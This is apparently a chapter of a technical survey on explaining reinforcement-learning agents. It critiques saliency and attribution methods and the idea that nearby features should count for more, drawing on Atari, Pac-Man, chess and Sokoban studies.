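Designers often choose a potential that estimates how good a state is. In one experiment Klassen describes, the agent crosses a grid, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Shaping subtracts this potential from the Q-values, which removes most of the effect of distance on them. An attribution of the raw Q-value could then make distance look important in an agent trained without shaping and unimportant in one trained with it, even if both take the same route.

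The agents' behaviour during training may not reveal the difference either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares an agent that receives the extra rewards with one that does not but whose initial Q-values include the potential. The two make the same updates throughout, so their Q-values always differ by Φ(s). For a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

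In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the rewards leave the Q-values, the probabilities or the best actions unchanged. Their theorems concern ideal agents in a fixed environment with finitely many states.

| What stays the same | Changes to the rewards that preserve it |
|---|---|
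| Q-values | Moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average |
| Softmax probabilities | The above, and shaping with a potential |
| Best actions in every state | The above, and anything else that keeps the same actions best, such as multiplying all rewards by 10 |
| Best actions in the states that the agent visits | The above, and large changes elsewhere, as long as they do not make it attractive to leave the usual route |

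An observer who only sees an agent play can therefore rule out very few of the Q-values it might have. An explanation can remove the effect of shaping by explaining the *advantage* of an action, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state under the agent's policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping with a potential leaves the advantage unchanged. However, multiplying the rewards by 10 still multiplies the advantage by 10.

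### States that never occur

Two agents that make the same choices throughout every game can still respond differently to inputs that never occur in a game, and most attribution methods run the network on such inputs.

Suppose one piece of wall is in the maze in every game, and let $w$ be 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise. A second agent has the same Q-value for west as the original, but its Q-value for east is $m + 5(1-w)$. While the wall is present, the two agents have equal Q-values and play identically. Occlusion removes the wall. This changes nothing for the original agent, so the wall scores 0. For the second agent, the value of east rises from 1 to 6 and the probability of west drops from 0.73 to 0.02. The wall therefore scores 0.71, more than the near pellet's 0.46, even though it is present in every game.

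Other methods are also affected by this difference. Integrated gradients fades the wall in from an empty maze, and LIME greys out patches that may contain the wall. Even the plain gradient depends on how the network's output would change if the wall were slightly fainter.

Training does little to make a network respond sensibly to impossible screens, because its moves there never affect its reward. In their benchmark of Atari agents, Huber and colleagues noticed that some agents gave a completely obscured screen a higher value than the real one. Experimenters can avoid impossible screens by moving objects within the game, as Atrey and colleagues did with Breakout, but the agent may never reach the resulting states in its own play.

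Chen and colleagues add that no attribution can be right about every possible change to the state unless the policy is linear.

Models trained on the same data can make the same predictions while relying on different features, which is called the *Rashomon effect*. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested whether agents that behave identically receive different attributions in practice. They trained 100 networks, differing only in their random seeds, to copy an ideal taxi driver who completes five jobs without running out of fuel.

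New passengers appear at random places, so a few test runs could not show that two networks behave alike. The researchers instead used a model checker, a program that examines everything that can happen under a given policy. It showed that 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten state features for each network by gradient scores, combined over all the states in the training data. The paper lists 21 of the 82 networks, with nine different rankings among them, but the differences are fairly small. All 21 networks have the same top four features: a feature called "done", the fuel and the taxi's two coordinates. The order of these four varies a little, as does the order of the features near the bottom.

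Oddly, "done" comes first in every listed ranking. If it marks the end of the game, as the name suggests, it has the same value every time the taxi has to choose a move. Its high score would then reflect how the networks respond to a change that never happens during a drive.

Still, the differences between such networks can matter. When Gross and colleagues gave five of the identical networks seven jobs instead of five, one always finished, one finished 94 per cent of the time, one 18 per cent, and two never did. An attribution that reveals such hidden differences could help users anticipate failures before the task changes. The experiment does not show that gradient rankings do this, because nobody checked whether they predict which networks fail.

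### Randomisation tests

Even a method that ignores the network gives the same scores to two networks that count as the same agent, so an explanation should also change when the agent has learned something different.

*Randomisation tests*, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2018, check whether an explanation method depends on what the network learned. The experimenter replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and uses the method to draw a new saliency map for the same state after each replacement. If the new map closely resembles the original, the method depends little on what the network learned.

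The randomisation test is compatible with implementation-invariance, although both involve changing the weights. If $f_\theta$ is the function that a network with weights θ computes, implementation-invariance requires the attribution to depend on θ only through $f_\theta$. Moving a constant from one layer to another doesn't change $f_\theta$, so the scores should stay the same. Randomising a layer almost always changes $f_\theta$, so the scores should normally change too. A map that marks every edge on the screen is implementation-invariant but fails the randomisation test. DeepLIFT is not implementation-invariant, as we saw with the two small networks that subtract 1 in different places, but it could still pass the randomisation test.

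Huber and colleagues ran randomisation tests on deep Q-networks for four Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout), using 1,000 states from each. They compared occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, LIME and *RISE*, which hides random parts of the screen many times and scores each pixel by the average Q-value when it was visible.

Most of the maps changed substantially when the weights changed. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when only the output layer was random. This is a serious weakness because the output layer turns the network's earlier computations into values for the actions.

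To find the cause, the researchers altered the method in two ways. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. The original formula adds up the squared changes for all actions, and replacing it with one that uses only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer. They suspect that the original formula measures general disturbance in the outputs and provides little information about the particular action.

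LIME's maps also looked similar before and after randomisation, but only on one of three measures, which compares edges. This is probably because LIME divides a given screen into the same patches whatever the network's weights, so the borders between the patches stay in the same place.

These tests can only identify methods that hardly depend on the network. A method could compute something useless from the weights and still pass, because its output would change when the weights did.

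### State values and action preferences

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the agents' outputs. Their *insertion test* starts with an entirely black screen or one filled with random noise. It uncovers the real picture 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the screen, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. At each step, the network computes a value for the action it chose for the full picture. If the scores are right, this value should rise early, which makes the area under its curve large.

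They ran the test with two outputs. The Q-value, divided by its value for the full picture, mainly measures how good the state is. The advantage measures how strongly the agent prefers the chosen action. For Pac-Man, the average areas were:

| Method, and how it hides pixels | Q-value, black screen | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black screen | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
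| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Huber and colleagues conclude that SARFA best identifies what matters for the preference between actions, and that occlusion best identifies what matters for the value of the state. In the tests with a black screen, SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. Occlusion did best on the Q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite, but versions of LIME beat it in the other two games.

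The division makes sense because SARFA discards changes that affect all actions equally, as a change in the state's value does. A high score suggests that the state is valuable but doesn't help Pac-Man choose which way to turn. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the score display, whereas the other methods' maps regularly did.

The method for hiding pixels mattered at least as much as the choice between SARFA and occlusion. Black occlusion did very well when the test also used black, but worse than a random map when the test used noise. Grey occlusion did the reverse. With noise, a random map had the highest advantage score in Frostbite and Space Invaders until the researchers changed how occlusion and SARFA hid pixels. The margins were tiny compared with the variation between states, but a useful method should clearly beat a random map.

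Like the methods it compares, the insertion test uses screens that never occur in play, such as a half-uncovered black screen. A high score shows that a map matches the network's response to pixels emerging from black or from noise, but it is weaker evidence about why the agent moves as it does in a normal game.

### Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The framework of Beechey and colleagues avoids impossible states and scores behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately. All three kinds of score are Shapley values, and they differ only in $v(C)$, the output when the agent knows just the features in $C$:

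$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\big[G\mid s\big]$$

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat v(s')$$

Here $p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$, among the states it visits that share the known features. The probability of action $a$ in $s'$ is $\pi(s',a)$, and $\hat v(s')$ is the predicted future reward. For outcomes, $G$ is the reward the agent actually collects. The policy $\mu_C$ uses only the known features whenever the agent is in state $s$, and follows the normal policy everywhere else.

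Their car that follows road signs shows how the three can disagree. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but a left turn would lead to the destination by an equally long route. The second sign points left and gives 2 miles, and there a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Each move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. The total reward is therefore 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At each junction, the direction and the distance get equal scores:

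| What the scores explain | First junction, each feature | Second junction, each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn that the car takes) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the reward, because both routes are equally good. The sign still lowers the prediction from 8.5, the average of the two junctions, to 8, because it shows that the destination is far away.

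In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected reward is zero in every state. In one state, the agent will lose unless it blocks the opponent's line at once. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, but the prediction scores are zero for every square because the predicted result is a draw wherever the marks are. Explaining the value of the state would therefore reveal nothing about the need to block.

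The separate targets also help decide which agents count as the same. Shaping with a potential does not change the behaviour scores, because the action probabilities stay the same. It does not change the outcome scores either, because it changes the reward collected from a given state by the same amount under every policy. The prediction scores do change, as they should, because the agent trained with shaping predicts a different total. Multiplying all Q-values by 10 does not change the behaviour scores of an agent that always takes the best action, because its actual action probabilities are still 0 and 1.

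Behaviour scores use only states that the agent visits, so two agents that always play alike get the same scores. In the earlier example, the permanent piece of wall scores 0 for both agents because knowing it is there never narrows down the state. Outcome scores can still differ between such agents, because an agent that acts on partial information may leave its usual route and reach states where the two agents differ.

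Beechey and colleagues put the limit for exact calculation at roughly the size of their Minesweeper example, which has 16 squares and about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* proposes training one network to estimate $v(C)$ and another to estimate the Shapley values. The first network receives a placeholder for each unknown feature, which is acceptable because this network, unlike the agent, is trained to interpret the placeholder. The estimates are exact if both networks are flexible enough and reach the best possible fit. Otherwise, two identical agents could receive different explanations because the explaining networks learned slightly different estimates.

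The behaviour scores can also be identical for two agents that would act differently in a new situation, and better approximations would not fix this. Suppose one car follows the direction on the signs, while another ignores it and turns right when the sign gives 10 miles and left when it gives 2. On this road they make the same turns, so the framework gives both cars the same scores, 0.25 for the direction and 0.25 for the distance. If a new sign pointed left and gave 10 miles, the first car would turn left and the second would turn right. To find this out in advance, an analyst has to test the cars on a sign that neither has encountered.

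## Why should nearby features count for more?

User-invariance and implementation-invariance limit what may change an explanation. Proportionality constrains an explanation's content by requiring things the agent can soon interact with to count for more than things it can't. To judge this requirement, we need to know how to measure "soon" and whether agents depend more on what is near.

### Three measures of reachability

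Chen and colleagues used a different measure of reachability in each of their three games. In the table, the agent is at $(x_p,y_p)$ and the feature at $(x_q,y_q)$.

| Game | Measure | Reason for choosing it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Grid distance, $\lvert x_p-x_q\rvert+\lvert y_p-y_q\rvert$ | Pac-Man moves only horizontally or vertically | Walls |
| Space Invaders | Straight-line distance, $\sqrt{(x_p-x_q)^2+(y_p-y_q)^2}$ | A closer alien is more likely to hit the agent | Whether a shield stands in between |
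| Breakout | One plus the number of bricks between the brick and the agent | The ball bounces off any brick it hits | How far the brick is to the left or right |

These measures are rough. A pellet on the other side of a wall can be two squares away by grid distance but take Pac-Man a dozen moves to reach. Ghosts move too, so Pac-Man can meet a ghost four squares away after two moves but needs four to reach a pellet at the same distance. The Space Invaders measure reflects what can reach the agent rather than how near it is. The Breakout measure covers only bricks, so it leaves out the ball.

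The three measures of reachability also have the wrong sign. The definition requires more influence at higher reachability, but all three measures are distances, which increase as a feature becomes harder to reach. If grid distance were the reachability score, a pellet across the maze would score 20 and an adjacent one 1, so the explanation would have to depend more on the distant pellet. Chen and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, since their rule for predicting actions keeps only features within a maximum distance.

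A consistent version uses distance throughout. Let $d_i$ be the distance to feature $i$, and let $I_i$ be how strongly the explanation's output depends on that feature. For two features of the same kind, such as two pellets,

$$d_i<d_j \;\Longrightarrow\; I_i\ge I_j$$

Features are compared only with others of the same kind. Otherwise, a pellet one square away would have to count for at least as much as a ghost two squares away. The Pac-Man experiments therefore test food, ghosts, scared ghosts and capsules separately.

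The criterion only requires that influence never rise with distance. Pellets at distances of 1, 2 and 4 could have influences of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, or of 1, 0.1 and 0. If influence had to be proportional to 1/distance, the influences would have to be 1, 1/2 and 1/4, or a multiple of these.

### The argument from discounting

In the 2020 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues argued that nearby features should count for more because agents discount future rewards. They therefore doubted maps from plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad that gave relatively high scores to food far from Pac-Man.

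The strength of this argument depends on the discount factor, which is 0.95 for the paper's Pac-Man agent. The Breakout and Space Invaders agents come from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, where Greydanus and colleagues trained them with a factor of 0.99.

| Delay in steps | Weight at 0.95 | Weight at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

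Even with a discount factor of 0.95, the decline is gradual. A pellet 20 steps away keeps more than a third of its value, so three of them are worth slightly more than one pellet Pac-Man can eat immediately. At 0.99, pellets 4 and 20 steps away have similar values. Danger can make the decline steeper. If a ghost had a 2 per cent chance of catching Pac-Man at every step, the weight at 20 steps with a discount factor of 0.95 would be 0.24 instead of 0.36.

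The argument is stronger for the order in which an agent should collect things. Suppose Pac-Man has four pellets beside it to the west and thirty far to the east, which it can only start eating after a delay of 20 steps. Each pellet is worth 1 before discounting, Pac-Man eats one per step once it reaches a group, and there are no ghosts. If Pac-Man went straight to either group, the near one would be worth 3.7 and the far one 5.6. But going west first delays the eastern pellets by only eight steps, for a total of 7.4, whereas going east first delays the western pellets by about 70 steps, for a total of at most 5.7. Pac-Man should therefore go west first, even if the eastern pellets never ran out.

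In this example, the two groups of pellets contribute equally to the Q-value of going west, about 3.7 each. A heat map of that Q-value could therefore put half its brightness in the east, although only the western pellets make west the better move. This is a good reason to emphasise nearby features when explaining an action.

It does not work for all rewards, though. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can go down to collect four coins worth 1 each, after one, two, three and four steps, or up to collect a chest worth 4 after four steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the coins are worth 3.52 in total and the chest 3.26, so the drone goes down.

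If we turn these values into probabilities with the softmax and remove one object at a time, the occlusion score for "down" is 0.23 for the nearest coin, 0.20 for the farthest coin and −0.41 for the chest. Discounting makes the nearer coins count slightly more, but the chest counts about twice as much as the coin at the same distance because it is worth four times as much. If the chest were worth 4.5, the drone would go up and leave all the coins.

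Discounting also depends on when a reward arrives, which may have little to do with where a feature is. Towers and colleagues retrained agents to predict each of their next 40 rewards separately, then used Grad-CAM to draw a map for each prediction. In a Breakout example, the map for the next step's reward was brightest at the ball. In the map for the reward 40 steps later, the bricks mattered more than the ball. Both maps were for the same screen, so every object's distance from the paddle was unchanged. This is a single example, but it shows why a fixed distance can't be used as a substitute for time.

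### The argument from what players expect

The 2021 version appeals instead to what players would find convincing. Someone who has played Pac-Man expects a ghost two squares away to matter more than one on the other side of the maze.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation's *plausibility* (how convincing it is to people) with its *faithfulness*, or fidelity (how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output). In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may rely on reasoning that the program never used.

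They advise against using human judgement to assess fidelity, since people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. They also advise against tests that depend on ideas about what the model *should* do. The 2021 argument for proportionality depends on such an idea, so it supports proportionality only as a condition for plausibility.

Players' expectations are still some evidence. An agent that wins 90 per cent of its games probably responds to nearby ghosts, so a map that leaves them dark is suspect. But the fault could lie with the attribution method or with the agent, and the player can't tell which from surprise alone. If the agent is at fault, changing the map to match the player's expectations hides the problem.

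Even if giving nearby features more weight helped users, that would not show that the explanations were accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map for a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight words and would make better decisions, even though those words had nothing to do with the classifier's output.

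*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because persuasion is a goal of whoever gives the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations, patterns that happen to accompany the right answer but aren't a good reason for it.

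### Does proportionality describe the agent or the explanation?

Proportionality could be a claim that distant features influence agents less than nearby ones. If this is true of a particular agent, a faithful attribution will show it even if proportionality isn't imposed. Proportionality could also be a rule that explanations should emphasise nearby features whatever the agent does. The two readings lead to the same explanation if the agent depends mainly on nearby features, but otherwise following the rule makes the explanation less faithful.

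Greydanus and colleagues, for example, coded a strong agent's most probable move as a pattern of "hint" pixels at the top of the screen and trained new agents to copy the strong agent's moves. They trained other agents the same way but with random hints. They could tell the two groups apart by looking at the heat maps, but not by watching the agents play.

An agent can never interact with a hint pixel, so hint pixels have the lowest possible reachability. An explanation that followed the rule would leave out the hints and point to the ball and the paddle instead. The hints encode the moves of a player that responds to the ball, so this false explanation might predict most of the agent's moves correctly and therefore look right.

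The same researchers used heat maps to look for faults in agents that played worse than people. In the racing game Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car. In Frostbite, where the agent has to jump between platforms, it highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. If these readings are correct, dimming distant features would have hidden the faults. The readings are less certain than the hint example because the researchers interpreted the maps by eye and had not planted the faults themselves.

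There are still reasons to favour nearby features in a stand-in model. Some attribution methods are noisy and give many distant features small, unreliable scores, so leaving those features out may improve the model's predictions of the agent's actions. A short explanation also has to omit something. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no simplified explanation will be faithful everywhere, and suggest measuring how faithful it is for particular tasks or groups of inputs. For Pac-Man, this could mean using an explanation limited to nearby features only in states where removing the distant ones does not change the agent's move.

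Another option is to ask about the near future directly. With the separate reward predictions of Towers and colleagues, an analyst can ask which features matter for, say, the next five rewards, without assuming that those features are nearby. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits Q-values by time step, and can divide them further by the source of the reward. The method of Towers and colleagues requires retraining, so its maps explain a new network. In their tests the retrained agents played about as well as the originals, with average scores of 399 and 387 in Breakout, but the two networks may still rely on different features.

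### Two properties with similar names

*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) uses "proportionality" for a different property, which requires equal shares of an attribution to have equal effects on the network's output, wherever the features are. Three of its four authors also worked on the Pac-Man paper, so the two uses are easy to confuse.

Their test looks only at features with positive scores. It first removes features from the highest score down, until those removed account for a share $k$ of the total. It then starts again with the full input and removes features from the lowest score up, until they account for the same share. If $R$ is the network's output after each removal, the error is

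$$N^k=\big\lvert R_{\text{highest first}}(k)-R_{\text{lowest first}}(k)\big\rvert$$

A smaller error is better, and the full measure combines the errors for all values of $k$ from 0 to 1. A second version of the test adds features to an empty input instead of removing them. Completeness only fixes the sum of all the scores, so it does not guarantee a good result in either version. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but on 9,600 photographs it was not significantly better than multiplying the plain gradient by the input, and no method did best on all the measures.

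The two kinds of proportionality can conflict. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that computes $2x_1+x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. Suppose a network has learned this function, where $x_1$ represents a distant pellet and $x_2$ an adjacent one. Removing the distant pellet lowers the output by 2 and removing the adjacent one lowers it by 1, so Wang and colleagues would want scores in the ratio 2 to 1. Proportionality to reachability would require the adjacent pellet to score at least as high as the distant one, which would misrepresent how the network uses them.

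"Reachability" also has a second meaning. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) explains an agent's move by showing a *counterfactual* state, one in which the agent would have chosen the action the user asks about. In one game, the agent has to shoot a dragon, but trees or walls may block the shot. If a user asks why the agent moved up instead of shooting, RACCER might show a state in which the agent has a clear line of fire.

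Here reachability describes the whole alternative state. It is the number of actions in the sequence $A$ that leads there from the current state $x$:

$$R(x,A)=\mathrm{len}(A)$$

The program looks for alternatives with low "reachability", so a high value again means that something is hard to reach. It does this because two states can look alike and still be many moves apart, and advice that takes too long to follow is of little use. This requirement is not a claim about which features influence the agent, so it does not raise the same problem of fidelity. Counting actions would also improve the Pac-Man measure, because a wall would increase the count.

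In a user study, 63 people who saw RACCER's alternatives correctly predicted the agent's actions 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for 58 people who saw alternatives from a method that does not account for how to reach them (p = 0.0185). Reachability may not explain the difference, because RACCER also selects for alternatives that the agent is likely to reach under its own policy and in which it reliably chooses the desired action.

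### Attribution methods do not measure reachability

The standard attribution methods have no term for reachability. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that three choices define 26 removal-based methods: how to remove a feature, which output to examine, and how to turn the results into scores. None of these choices involves the distance between a feature and an agent. Occlusion, for example, uses the same formula for a pellet beside Pac-Man and for one across the maze. Gradient methods use only slopes, and the two parts of SARFA compare only action probabilities.

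LIME weights each altered copy of a state by its distance from the original state, not by the altered feature's distance from the agent. Removing a nearby pellet from Pac-Man's grids changes as many entries as removing a distant one, so LIME gives both copies the same weight. Distance can also be a feature itself, as on the road signs in Beechey and colleagues' example, but its prediction score there has the same size at 10 miles as at 2, differing only in whether it is positive or negative.

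If an attribution gives low scores to distant features, the pattern must therefore come from how the network responds to the inputs that the method tries, or from a filter that somebody added afterwards. Such a filter multiplies each score by a weight $w$ that falls with distance:

$$A'_i=w(d_i)\,A_i(f,s)$$

The network's Q-values already include discounting, so using the discount factor for the weight, with $w(d)=0.95^d$, discounts distant features twice. If a pellet 20 steps away adds 0.36 to the Q-value, the filter reduces its score to 0.13, as if it were 40 steps away. Someone who sees only the filtered map can't tell how much of the decline with distance comes from the agent, so an analyst who uses a filter should publish the original scores as well.

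## Do agents respond less to what is far away?

A filter by distance does little harm if the agent mostly ignores distant features anyway. Chen and colleagues tested whether this is true of a Pac-Man agent. They took 6,000 states from 20 games, altered everything at one grid distance from Pac-Man, and checked whether the network then chose a different action. If $a(s)$ is the action in state $s$, and $s_{-d}$ is the same state with everything at distance $d$ altered, they measured

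$$C(d)=\text{share of states in which } a(s_{-d})\neq a(s)$$

Alterations far from Pac-Man rarely changed the action.

This test suits the question better than a heat map because it records what the agent chooses. It supports proportionality for the next move of one agent in one game. Chen and colleagues also treat high scores for distant features as a sign that an attribution method is unfaithful, but such scores can be correct. If removing a distant capsule cuts the probability of moving west from 0.9 to 0.6, the capsule should get a high score even though Pac-Man still goes west.

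The reason may be that Pac-Man has to eat all the pellets eventually, and can usually still eat the distant ones whichever way it turns now. Discounting probably doesn't explain the result. The paper has one Pac-Man agent that receives grids and another that receives the screen image, and doesn't specify which one was tested here. However, the number of states and games matches the experiments with the screen image. That agent comes from the same collection as the Breakout and Space Invaders agents, whose discount factor of 0.99 shrinks later rewards only slowly.

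The test could also miss some influence of distant features. Suppose the nearest food is three pellets in one corridor, 14, 15 and 16 squares to the east, and the only other food is 20 squares to the west. Pac-Man goes west if all three pellets disappear. If only one disappears, it still goes east for the other two, so $C(d)$ counts no change at any of the three distances.

The number of features also varies with distance. From the middle of a 20-by-11 maze, 20 squares are five steps away but only two are 15 steps away, so the test has few chances to change the move at the longest distances. The agent that receives the screen image has a memory layer that carries over information from earlier frames, so if the test altered only the current frame, the agent could still act on its memory of the distant features.

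### Enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues watched saliency maps of an agent that plays Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man, and enemies seemed brighter to them when they were close to the player. To check this, they recorded the distance and brightness of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play. Then they moved enemies closer or farther away and measured the brightness again.

The table gives the correlations between distance and brightness. A negative number means that an enemy was brighter when it was closer.

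| Enemy | Object saliency, normal play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blur method, normal play | Blur method, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

With object saliency, moving the enemies made hardly any difference. The correlations lie between −0.063 and 0.039, and none is significant. In normal play, enemy 4 was brighter when it was close and enemy 3 when it was far away. (The figure of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the reported p-value of 0.35.)

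The blur method's maps gave more support to the impression, since all five enemies were brighter at close range in normal play. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still showed the pattern (p = 0.01), and with five enemies, at least one such result would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Something else that changes during the game, such as the player's position in the maze, may have affected both how close the enemies were and how bright they appeared.

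Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance has at best a very weak effect on saliency, but the object-saliency results for moved enemies can't rule out a modest effect. Judging by the p-values, those results come from only about 110 to 150 measurements for each enemy except the first, and a correlation of 0.2 can easily fail to reach significance in a sample of that size.

The study tests saliency methods, not the agent's behaviour, and nobody recorded whether the player turned away when an enemy came close. The flat correlations could mean that the agent responds to enemies equally at every distance, or that it dodges only nearby enemies and the maps failed to show this. To find out which, an experimenter would have to move an enemy and see what the player does next, as Chen and colleagues did with the features in Pac-Man.

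### A score the agent cannot touch

Atrey and colleagues did measure behaviour in another study of the same agent. The on-screen score was often as bright as the player on the saliency maps. They suggested that the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or might use the score to look up its next move, since Amidar unfolds the same way every time.

They changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 games with each. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. Total reward differed from normal in all four conditions, typically because the player died early. Play suffered most clearly with the resets and the random numbers, which made the score jump about. Yet the brightness of the score followed almost the same course as in normal play.

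The correlations between the change in reward and the change in object saliency were weak, ranging from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's main text describes only one of the four as significant, but three are significant according to the p-values in its appendix. Either way, someone looking at the saliency maps could not have predicted how badly each change would affect the agent.

The drop in reward shows that the score influenced the agent's moves, but not how the agent uses the score in normal play. A half-cleared maze with a score of 0 never occurs in normal play, and its unfamiliarity alone might disrupt the agent's behavior.

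The player can never interact with the score, so a filter by distance would hide this influence. Suppose an attribution gives the score display 0.4 and an enemy two squares away 0.3. If the display is 30 squares from the player and the filter multiplies each attribution by $0.95^d$, where $d$ is the distance in squares, the display's attribution drops to 0.09 and the enemy's to 0.27. A filter that keeps only features within four squares removes the display altogether. In both cases, the user would conclude that the agent was mainly watching the enemy. The "hint" pixels in the Atari experiment by Greydanus and colleagues raised the same problem, but researchers had planted those pixels, whereas this agent came to depend on the score through ordinary training.

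### Looking ahead in chess

In chess, a rook can cross the board in one move, so the number of moves is a better guide than the number of squares to what a player can soon interact with. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether a network's choice of move depends on moves it would make later. They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search that normally tries out continuations, so the network had to choose its move in a single pass.

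They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each had one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and a third move, which is the player's second. In their example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

The main experiment used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's internal values with the corresponding values from another run. The researchers changed each position slightly so that a different move was best, and ran the network on both versions. They then reran the original position with the internal values for one square copied from the altered version. If the network needed the information stored at that square, it should now give the original position's best move a lower probability.

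The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

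Other interventions traced how this information travels. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried it from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Blocking just this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. When the researchers blocked the information that the third move's destination sends out through heads specialised in the relevant piece, such as a rook, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. A simple *probe*, a small model trained to read information from the network's internal values, identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

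These effects are strong, but the researchers chose difficult puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead. The network also learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search, so agents that learn by trial and error may not acquire the same ability.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe became less accurate for later moves, and the seventh seemed close to the network's limit. This fits a version of proportionality that measures distance in moves. But the influence of the fifth move depended strongly on the type of position: it was large in puzzles where the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth on a new one, and barely visible in some others. A single curve of influence that falls with distance would misrepresent both kinds of puzzle.

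*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead. Finding a future move represented inside a network is therefore not enough to explain its choice. An analyst also has to check that disturbing that representation changes the choice.

These findings are also hard to express as an attribution. The rook's future square may be empty, so occlusion has nothing to remove there. A map could highlight the rook, the knight and the king without showing that h4 is the important square.

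### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The board is small, but a push can cause a failure dozens of steps later. Suppose one box is next to the player and another is on the far side of the board. The near box can reach either of two targets, but the far box can reach only the one closer to the player. The player should therefore push the near box to the more distant target, even though the closer one would be better if the far box were not there. An explanation limited to the player's surroundings would leave out the far box, which is the reason for the first push.

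Two research groups studied Sokoban agents that learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game's rules. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like a plan.

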